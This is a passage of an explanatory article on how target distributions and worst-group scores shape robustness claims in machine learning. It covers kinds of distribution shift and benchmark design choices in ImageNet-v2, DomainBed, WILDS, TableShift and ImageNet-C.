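# How target distributions are chosen for robustness claims, and the role of worst-group performance

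## What does it mean to say that a model is robust?

In machine learning, a robust model is one that keeps working when the data change. Many of these models are classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a chest X-ray, and return a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To train a classifier, developers collect many correctly labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well. The examples come from particular places and years, but the model is then used elsewhere, where patients, machines and record-keeping may differ. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in testing or in use.

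Accuracy often falls under such a shift. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, collects several cases. One pneumonia classifier was accurate because it relied on incidental features, such as hooks at the edges of the X-ray images, that another hospital's images might not contain. A model for diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many photographs because the clinics were poorly lit.

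No model performs well under every possible change, so a claim of robustness has to refer, explicitly or implicitly, to some set of conditions. These conditions are called the target distribution, which is the distribution of inputs and correct outputs on which somebody claims or requires that the model performs well. Benchmark builders, companies, auditors and regulators all choose target distributions. They also choose whether to require good results on average or in every group of patients or users, and the same model can pass under one choice and fail under another.

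### Expected error and the held-out test

A data distribution P specifies how often each combination of an input X and a correct label Y occurs. For a hospital, P reflects patients' ages, how many of them have pneumonia, which scanners the hospital uses, and how sick and healthy lungs look on the images. Nobody can write P down, but statisticians treat the hospital's records as a random sample from it.

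Relative to P, the quality of a model f comes down to one number, its expected error or risk:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) ~ P

The loss function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. E stands for expectation, an average over all pairs (X, Y) weighted by their probability under P. With the 0/1 loss, R(f) is the probability of a wrong label, and accuracy is 1 − R(f). Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for a model with a low average loss on the training sample and uses that average in place of R(f).

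Accuracy on the training examples can overstate a model's accuracy under P, because a flexible model can fit accidents of those examples. Developers therefore keep part of the data back and test on it only once the model is final. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if nobody used the N held-out examples to pick the model, the share it labels correctly is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy under P, and a large discrepancy becomes improbable as N grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). For 1,000 images and a gap of 5 percentage points, the chance is at most about 1.3%. This guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps adjusting the model against the same test images.

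The guarantee covers only P. Suppose that the held-out images come from hospital A, while images from hospital C follow a different distribution, Q. The model has a separate expected error under Q, which no number of test images from hospital A can determine. If nothing limits how far the two distributions may differ, performance after the shift "can be arbitrarily poor" (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*).

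Test data can differ from the data a model is used on even within a single hospital. Castro and colleagues describe a collection of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so the collection does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets reproduces this bias in both, so the test will not reveal it. Once the model is in use, images come without confirmed diagnoses, which makes a fall in accuracy hard to notice.

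### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) equals both P(X) · P(Y given X) and P(Y) · P(X given Y). Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and correct output, P(Y given X), stays the same. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on radiologists' outlines of scans from mostly older patients and then used in a clinic on patients of other ages. Brains look different at different ages, but a radiologist would still draw the same outline on the same scan. Even under this mild kind of shift, there is no guarantee that the model will work on kinds of image that were absent from the training data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also counts differences in scanners and protocols as covariate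 shift. Castro and colleagues classify those separately as "acquisition shift", because a new scanner changes how the same anatomy appears on the image, which can also change the relation between image and diagnosis.

**Label shift**, which medical writers call prevalence shift, is a change in how common each label is, with P(X given Y) fixed. For example, more of a hospital's patients have pneumonia in winter, but infected lungs look the same as in summer. This change can affect the correct prediction for a single image. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, then by Bayes' rule a patient with the shadow has a 47% chance of having it (0.08 out of 0.17). If 40% have it, the chance is 84% (0.32 out of 0.38). A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct for the shift, for instance by weighting each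 training example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one.

**Conditional shift** is a change in P(Y given X), the relation between input and correct output. Label shift causes such a change as a by-product, as the shadow example shows. Conditional shift is harder to handle when the relation changes for some other reason. For example, two centres in an international project may grade the same image on different scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling differs. Someone may have to recalibrate or redo the labels.

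The terms for these shifts are not settled. Castro and colleagues call the labelling case "annotation shift" and match it roughly to "concept shift" in machine learning. They call a change in how a disease shows itself in the body "manifestation shift" and match it to the general machine-learning term "conditional shift". Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with COVID-19, which mutated between 2020 and 2022 so that a dry cough and a loss of smell became less common among the infected. By the definitions above, that is not pure label shift, because the symptoms changed as well as the number of people infected.

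**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of groups already present in the training data. If P is a mixture, P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, with one component for each group, only the weights w change. This happens, for example, when a veterans' hospital with few female patients adopts a chest X-ray model trained on equal numbers of men and women. Patient populations also commonly differ in age, race and ethnicity.

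Real datasets seldom differ by only one kind of shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compared skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, and found that they differed in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season all at once. It is also hard to infer the cause of a shift from a model's behaviour. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a new scanner and a rise in disease can change a model's outputs in similar ways but require different corrections. Recalibrating for a new prevalence assumes that nothing else has shifted, and corrections for a new scanner fail if the prevalence has also changed. A claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore too vague to test unless it names the shift.

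### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

Freiesleben and Grote start from the observation that "robust" sounds like a property of one thing, as when people call a coffee machine robust, while any usable claim involves several. Something has to stay stable, something else has to vary, and the claim must fix how far each may move. In their formal version, robustness holds if and only if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α, for every m in D

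T is the robustness target, the quantity that should stay stable, which here is the model's accuracy in use. (This "target" is not a target distribution.) M is the modifier, the thing that varies, which here is the distribution of the data after deployment. D is the domain, the set of values of M that the claim covers, so choosing the target distributions corresponds to choosing D. The expression do(M = m) comes from the study of causation and means that somebody sets M to the value m. So T | do(M = m) is the accuracy the model would have if the deployment data followed m, whether or not anyone makes that change. The function d measures how far accuracy has moved from its value under training conditions. The tolerance α, which is zero or more, is the largest move the claim permits.

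Because the claim must hold for every distribution in D, a single distribution that pushes accuracy beyond the tolerance defeats it, however rare that distribution may be in practice. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by their likelihood and can therefore give a reassuring figure when a disastrous scenario is improbable. In their sense, a model is either robust or not, and every distribution in the domain counts equally. The tolerance to allow depends on how harmful errors would be, so it is smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

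Because d measures change from a baseline, a model can satisfy the inequality while performing badly. A classifier that guesses by coin toss on a two-label task scores about 50% on any distribution, so it passes with almost any tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote therefore add that a robustness analysis is only meaningful once the model does well enough on fresh data from the training distribution.

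Some engineering definitions of robustness also require good performance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), written for signal processing and wireless communication, treats a system as robust if its loss stays below a fixed threshold for every value of the uncertain factor in a stated set. The coin-tossing classifier fails that test if the threshold is set to require better-than-chance performance. Both definitions still require someone to specify the set.

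### Three hospitals

Suppose developers train a pneumonia classifier at hospital A, where it labels 92% of new X-rays correctly. It labels 88% correctly at hospital B and 71% at hospital C. The developers set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and measure the distance d as the drop in accuracy from hospital A.

Over the domain {A, B}, the largest drop is 92 − 88 = 4 points, so the model is robust, but adding C raises the largest drop to 92 − 71 = 21 points, and the same model is no longer robust. If a company sells it as "robust across hospitals" without naming the domain, a buyer cannot tell whether the company means {A, B}, where the claim is true, or {A, B, C}, where it is false.

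Whether the model counts as robust also depends on the other settings. With a tolerance of 25 points, it is robust over all three hospitals, though few clinicians would accept such a margin. If d measures change in either direction, a fourth hospital at which the model scored 98% would also break the claim, since a 6-point rise exceeds the 5-point tolerance. A domain can also mix patients from different hospitals. If a clinic receives patients like those of A and C, overall accuracy stays within the 5-point tolerance as long as patients like C's supply less than about 24% of the images, because each additional percentage point of their images lowers accuracy by 0.21 points.

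Average accuracy counts every test image once, so each hospital's weight is proportional to the number of images it contributes. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the named groups, which here is hospital C's 71%.

### Why the domain cannot be everything

A robustness claim has to specify its target distributions. Freiesleben and Grote reject universal domains because some deployment distribution always exists on which performance drops. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international standard for neural networks that the European Union has adopted, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No model with a useful level of accuracy can meet that description if it is read literally.

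For any classifier f with two labels, there is a distribution Q under which its expected error is 1. Let the correct label of every input in Q be the opposite of the one that f gives. This is an extreme conditional shift that may not occur in any hospital, but the argument also works without changing the labels, unless f never makes a mistake. Let Q contain only the images that f misclassifies. The relation between image and diagnosis is then the same as before, and f is again wrong every time.

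Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s about learning algorithms (procedures that turn data into a model). Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, introduce them with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Any prediction method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so its average error over all eight is 1/2. The general theorems extend this result to classification. If all possible learning situations are weighted equally, every algorithm has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen.

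People have taken this to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the equal weighting is a strong assumption. It describes a world in which past examples carry no information about new ones, so all methods do equally badly there. They accept a weaker claim, which requires no weighting, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does poorly while another such algorithm does well. The case against a universal domain requires only existence claims like this one, so their criticism does not undermine it.

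Its scope is limited, though. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes artificial cases. Hospital C has real patients, so this is no reason to exclude it, and no theorem settles whether a claim about the pneumonia classifier should cover them. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice to the user and the context, guided by which changes might occur and the worst case for which somebody needs a guarantee.

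A related problem arises for single inputs. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the requirement that whenever a model gives a certain answer, it gives the same answer on every input within a fixed distance. Suppose a picture of a handwritten 2 can be turned into a picture of a 7 through a series of realistic images, each within that distance of the last. If a classifier labels the first picture "2", the requirement forces it to label the next one "2" as well, and so on until it labels the 7 as a 2. An answer can therefore meet the requirement only if the model gives it everywhere or nowhere. Hornischer also proves a more general result that does not assume a continuous path, deriving a similar triviality from four principles about robustness and trustworthiness that are each plausible by themselves.

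These arguments mainly concern small changes to one input, so they apply to sets of distributions by analogy. Letting the safe distance vary from input to input avoids the collapse, but the resulting requirement is too weak. A typical neural network that reports a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9 would count as robust however badly its developers had trained it, because any score above 0.9 stays above it under a small enough change to the input. Hornischer finds a probabilistic notion more promising, in which the answer has to stay the same for most nearby inputs, with nearer ones counting for more. Applied to hospitals, this notion would no longer treat every member of the domain equally, and somebody would have to decide how much hospital C should count.

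## How do benchmark builders choose the distributions they test on?

Much of the evidence about robustness comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed division into training and test examples and a fixed score, which lets research groups compare their models. Its builders choose the target distribution for everyone who uses it. They decide where the test examples come from, which ones to discard, how to divide training from test data, and whether to score average or worst-group performance.

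### Repeating an old test

The least ambitious target is the distribution of an existing test. For much of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to make a second test set. They took candidate photographs from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar upload period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images in grids of 48 that showed a given class of object. The new set contained 10,000 images, enough to keep chance error within about one percentage point.

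If the copy had been faithful, every model should have roughly kept its score. Instead, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, and the model with the best original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues broke the change in error into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them. L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error, which is far too small to explain the drop. L(S) − L(D) measures how much years of tuning against the same images inflated the old scores, and L(D) − L(D′) measures the effect of any difference between the two distributions.

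The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy. Tuning should have inflated the newest models' old scores most, since they followed a long series of adjustments to the same test. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% fell to about 69% and a model at 60% to about 46%. This is an early case of "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which accuracy on new data rises in step with accuracy on familiar data. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to a difference between the distributions, though they could not rule out that tuning had made every model lose the same number of points.

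They also found out how little it takes to change the distribution. For each image they knew the selection frequency, meaning the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. From the same pool of candidates they assembled three test sets, all with correct labels:

| How the images were picked | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
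| To match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most frequently selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The spread of about 14 points is as wide as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested, excluding the early network AlexNet and a few models with similar accuracy to it. The description "photographs like those in ImageNet" therefore fits more than one target distribution. A cleaning rule that few users of the benchmark would think to ask about can change a model's score by as much as years of research have.

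### Hiding a whole domain

Other benchmarks make the test data different on purpose. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on several domains, such as hospitals or styles of drawing, and test it on one that it has not seen. (A domain in this sense is a single source or type of data, whereas Freiesleben and Grote use the word for the whole set of conditions that a robustness claim covers.)

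*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark made up of seven image datasets that researchers in the field already used. One of them, PACS, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Another, Terra Incognita, contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain of a dataset in turn, trained on the others, measured accuracy on the held-out domain and averaged the results. The average weights every domain equally, regardless of how many images it has or how likely anyone is to need a model for it.

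Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM, which is ordinary training, with eight methods that other researchers had proposed for this kind of problem. They trained 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy across the seven datasets, and the best special method averaged 67.2%. They tried three ways of choosing the training settings, and no special method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of them. Their ERM also scored higher than the best earlier results on four of the datasets, for instance 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. The result makes the special methods' earlier advantage over ERM look doubtful, because those comparisons had often used a weaker version of ERM. It does not show that the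 special methods are useless, since they might gain from the same treatment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the usefulness of the target distributions they inherited from earlier benchmarks. They point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as more useful tests.

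### Choosing the settings already assumes a target

Developers set a training method's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts. They usually try several values and keep the model that does best on validation data, a sample set aside for this purpose. In domain generalisation, it is unclear where this sample should come from, because developers are not supposed to have data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three options, each of which assumes something about what the target is like.

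The effect is clearest on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label varies by domain. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain.

| Source of the validation data | Assumption about the target | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
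| All training domains, pooled | It resembles the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | It comes from the same population of domains as the training domains | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The hidden test domain | Developers can obtain labelled examples from it | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has no advantage when settings are chosen on the training domains, but it leads by almost 12 points when they are chosen on the target itself. A paper that reported only the last row could present IRM as robust to changes of colour, although the gain depends on information from a distribution that was supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the last row as a valid benchmark result. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

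Among the model-selection rules in DomainBed that do not use target data, pooling validation data from the training domains worked best. Not all other benchmark builders have followed this rule, and the tumour dataset described next is one exception.

### Shifts from practice

Many robustness tests use changes that researchers made themselves. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise and other corruptions to photographs, and Waterbirds changes the backgrounds behind birds. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) wanted shifts that occur in actual use. They worked with specialists from each field to select and adapt ten existing datasets according to three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance, and the data split and the score had to reflect a real application. The training data also had to offer "potential leverage", meaning that it covered several labelled domains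 from which a method could learn what varies and what stays the same.

The Camelyon17 dataset in WILDS consists of small patches from microscope images of lymph nodes, and the model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The patches come from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue. Developers of medical models typically have data from a few hospitals and hope to sell to many, so Koh and colleagues test on a hospital that is absent from the training data. When settings were chosen using validation data from a hospital outside the training set, as WILDS does, an ERM model scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. When settings were chosen using data from the training hospitals, as in DomainBed, accuracy rose to 98.7% at the training hospitals but fell to 65.8% at the test hospital.

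Koh and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks give different results about validation partly because WILDS datasets tend to have more domains, and these are more alike than photographs and cartoons are. In Camelyon17, the "new hospitals" target is a single hospital, and they warn developers against fitting their methods to it. Accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that used the same method and data.

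Koh and colleagues' satellite dataset, FMoW, combines a shift in time with a shift across regions. A model must assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, because users will apply such a model to pictures taken after its training. Koh and colleagues score the model by its accuracy in the worst of five world regions, on the grounds that a tool for humanitarian or environmental work should not serve only places with plentiful data. An ERM model correctly classified 55% of the later images from the Americas but only about a third of those from Africa. The gap between regions appeared only on the later images, so a test that varied region but not year would have missed it.

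WILDS has no common score. Koh and colleagues chose one for each application, and several of these choices build a view about whose errors matter into the target:

| Dataset and task | Score | Comparison value | Value under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour tissue | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| FMoW: land use | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
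| Amazon: star ratings from reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| iWildCam: animal species | Macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones | 47.0 | 31.0 |

In CivilComments, each group combines a label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female. On the same test comments, the same model has an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. If Koh and colleagues had scored the dataset by its average, it would have shown no drop and failed their entry requirement.

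### Splits in tables of records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) extended the approach to data in rows and columns, such as survey answers and hospital records. Its formal criteria are more technical than those of WILDS. A dataset must be public and documented, contain no simulated data, have at least three features and 1,000 observations, mix feature types and support a yes-or-no prediction. Well-tuned standard models must also show a statistically significant "shift gap", the accuracy in the test domain minus the accuracy on new examples from the training domains. Beyond these criteria, Gardner and colleagues looked for variety in subject, data source and gap size.

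The final benchmark has 15 tasks, each split by a recorded characteristic. The task of predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days is split by source of admission, a diabetes diagnosis task by race, and a voting task by US region. The largest drop, 34.5 points, is for predicting whether pupils at other schools will answer the next question correctly. The smallest, 1.25 points, is for predicting income in a different region.

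The significance criterion favours large datasets, in which even a small gap can be distinguished from chance. The income task passes easily because the standard error of its gap is only 0.2 points. The voting task has a gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, which on those figures alone would miss the usual 5% threshold. The criterion requires only that the gap differ from zero, so a rise in accuracy could also qualify, but all 15 published gaps are drops.

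### Which distributions never reach a benchmark

Benchmark builders can only divide data by attributes that someone recorded. Koh and colleagues cite research finding that commercial speech recognition made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. They could not turn this into a dataset for WILDS because the companies' training data are not public, and the public collections they considered either lack a good range of speakers and accents or consist of people reading aloud. Privacy law also keeps many hospital records out of benchmarks. Usable data are therefore often scarcest in the areas where unequal performance could do the most harm.

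Requiring reliable labels also changes the target distribution. In the new ImageNet tests, models did best on the images that workers agreed on most. Builders who keep only examples with near-unanimous labels therefore tend to remove hard cases and raise every model's accuracy. In a medical benchmark, the same policy could remove the ambiguous scans on which doctors would most want a second opinion.

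Benchmark builders disagree about how plausible a split has to be. Koh and colleagues consider it less realistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime pictures and test it at night, because a sensible developer would include some night pictures. Gardner and colleagues motivate each of their splits, but their formal criteria use "real-world" to mean only that the data are not simulated. If a split removes a whole racial group or type of school from training, one can ask whether developers would really have no data from it. If they would have a little data, the split poses a harder problem than the one they face.

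The leverage requirement excludes shifts that look unsolvable. Koh and colleagues found a drop in performance on a genomics task, predicting where certain proteins bind to DNA in new cell types. They left the task out partly because they could not train one model that worked for all the cell types, even with examples from each. An abrupt change in clinical procedure may also leave a model with nothing from which to learn the new relation between input and label. Such conditional shifts occur in hospitals, but they are hard to include in a benchmark of this design.

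### What a required drop does to the evidence

WILDS admits a dataset only if standard models do much worse under the shift. TableShift accepts a significant gap in either direction, so it also leaves out shifts that make no measurable difference. Suppose builders examine 50 realistic shifts and find a serious drop in 10 of them. If they publish only those 10, every dataset in the benchmark will show a drop, and a reader may conclude that realistic shifts usually seriously hurt model performance, even though the builders found no serious drop in the other 40.

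Koh and colleagues also report shifts that caused little harm. A model that listed the types of object in driving photographs showed no substantial drop in performance across users, weather, times or places. Other researchers had found drops on the same photographs when the task was to locate or outline the objects, so the harm depends on the task as well as the shift. In many of the comparisons Koh and colleagues made with product reviews, performance dropped only modestly on reviews from other product categories or later periods.

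The rule can also exclude a dataset on which models serve some groups badly. Koh and colleagues studied records of New York police stops, in which a model had to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon really had one. (They oppose stop-and-frisk and any machine-learning version of it.) Accuracy differed widely by race and location, but training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. Those groups were not rare in the data either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They left the dataset out of WILDS because a distribution shift did not cause the gaps in accuracy. That fits the purpose of WILDS, but anyone who uses the benchmark to learn how badly models can treat a group will miss this kind of failure.

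Requiring a performance drop also affects comparisons between methods, because it selects shifts on which ordinary training (ERM) does badly and omits those on which it copes. The benchmark then misses any cases where a new method does worse than ERM on the omitted shifts, so the selection should favour the alternatives. Even so, when Koh and colleagues tested IRM, CORAL and group DRO (which trains for the worst group) on WILDS, in general none improved on ERM. The exception was CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. Because the selection was tilted against ERM, its overall results are stronger evidence in its favour than the same results on a neutral sample of shifts would be.

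The rule still makes sense for a benchmark used to develop new methods. Such a benchmark needs room for improvement, and a dataset on which ordinary training already works well cannot show whether a robustness method works. The rule becomes a problem when people use the same benchmark to estimate how fragile deployed models are.

Even a real drop in performance may come from a harder task rather than from the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for example, and densely packed heads are harder to count. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training another model on a mixture that included target data. For FMoW, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Much of the loss therefore came from not having trained on any of the later images.

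The shift gap in TableShift has no such control, because it compares scores on two different populations. Its size correlates at about 0.7 with changes in how common each label is. For example, a model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate where one person in ten has a condition and 60% accurate where four in ten have it. This produces a 30-point gap even though the model has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. A small gap can also mislead. Gardner and colleagues found that methods meant to improve robustness tended to narrow the gap by lowering accuracy in the training domains, without improving it in the test domain.

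### What the model has seen before

All these benchmarks keep the target out of the training data, but developers of image models usually start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet and train it further on the benchmark. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this leaks information about the test domains, many of which consist of ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet.

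To test this, they compared two ways of continuing the training. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the training domains, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer, so nearly everything the model has learned still comes from ImageNet. On the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. On the photographs in PACS, the two were about equal, with fine-tuning at 97.4% and linear probing at 97.7%. On Office-Home, a DomainBed dataset of everyday objects, linear probing did better on average, scoring 67.9% to fine-tuning's 65.5%. In most cases, the more a domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

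Yu and colleagues then started from a network trained on ImageNet's images without their labels. Fine-tuning now won on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. They recommend starting from such a network or from random weights, and testing each trained model on several hidden domains so that developers cannot tune its settings to one. Starting from the network trained without labels reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it, because that network was still trained on ImageNet's photographs.

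Two benchmark teams had already taken positions on outside data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built DomainBed, wrote in 2020 that banning modern techniques reduces the compute experiments need but makes them less like real use, and that benchmark rules should be realistic. Koh and colleagues, who built WILDS, keep one leaderboard for training methods that use the standard data and default models, and another for entries with new architectures or extra pretraining. These policies suit different claims. A company that needs photographs classified has no reason to mind if a model's accuracy comes mostly from pretraining. But this matters to a researcher who reads the same score as evidence that a method can learn from three domains how to handle a fourth, because the model may have already learned the fourth in pretraining.

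*GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) varies how much developers know about the target distribution. It is a benchmark for scientific data with a geometric structure, such as molecules and particle tracks. For each of its ten shifts, developers may see nothing from the target, some unlabelled examples, or a few labelled ones. Zou and colleagues classified the shifts by which step in the production of the data changes. In one physics task, the model trains on simulated collisions with a noise level of 10 background collisions and is tested at 50 or 90. The particles of interest leave the same tracks, but among more background tracks. In a materials task, the training labels come from a calculation that tends to underestimate an electronic property called the band gap, and the test labels come from a more accurate one that takes more computation. This is a conditional shift, because the correct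 output for the same material changes.

No method did best on all ten shifts. A few labelled target examples helped particularly when the relation between input and label had changed, as in the materials task. Because Zou and colleagues know what they changed, they can connect a method's failure to a particular kind of shift, which is difficult with two hospitals that differ in many ways. The approach requires a good understanding of how the data arise, and physicists understand particle collisions better than anyone understands online comments.

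## Should artificial shifts count, or only shifts found in the world?

Researchers who work with photographs can get the same kind of control as Zou and colleagues by altering the images. They add noise, blur or artificial snow, or search for tiny changes to the pixels that make a model err. These tests require few resources, and anyone can repeat them exactly. Critics reply that a robustness claim should rest on shifts that arise when people collect data or use a model. Much of the dispute depends on whether models that cope with the artificial changes also cope better with these naturally occurring shifts.

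### How ImageNet-C works

The standard artificial test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, and each has a counterpart in ordinary photography. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how a model handles changes that are new to it.

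They define corruption robustness as an average:

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], with c drawn from C and (x, y) from D

D is the distribution of clean images and their labels, and C is the set of corruptions. The definition gives each corruption c a weight that approximates how often it occurs in the world. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows these frequencies. The benchmark's score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur make up almost half of it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that occlusion, translation and rotation are missing from the benchmark. Snow counts as much as motion blur, even when the camera is in a warehouse and never encounters snow.

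For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the score. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7%, so by this measure it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

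ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report a second score, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing ResNet-50's result by AlexNet's. Suppose that under some corruption AlexNet's error averages 80% and ResNet-50's averages 61%. The first score is 61/80, or 76%. But AlexNet's error has risen by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by 37.1, so the second score is 102%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet on this second score.

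### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, take the separation of robustness from accuracy a step further. They ask whether a model does better under a shift than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure is effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. The function β gives the expected accuracy under the shift, which Taori and colleagues read off a trend line through models without special robustness training. The measure relies on "accuracy on the line", because without a stable trend a model has no baseline for comparison.

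Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. We can only approximate β here, because Taori and colleagues fit their line on a rescaled axis and we use the line from the second ImageNet test set, 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. This line predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. Effective robustness is then 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points for A and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points for B, although B is more accurate under the shift.

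Someone choosing between the two for use under that shift should still prefer B. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, but even there it can mislead, because a method can raise ρ by lowering standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a method makes to a given model's accuracy under the shift. They want a useful method to score above zero on both.

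### Does robustness to artificial shifts carry over?

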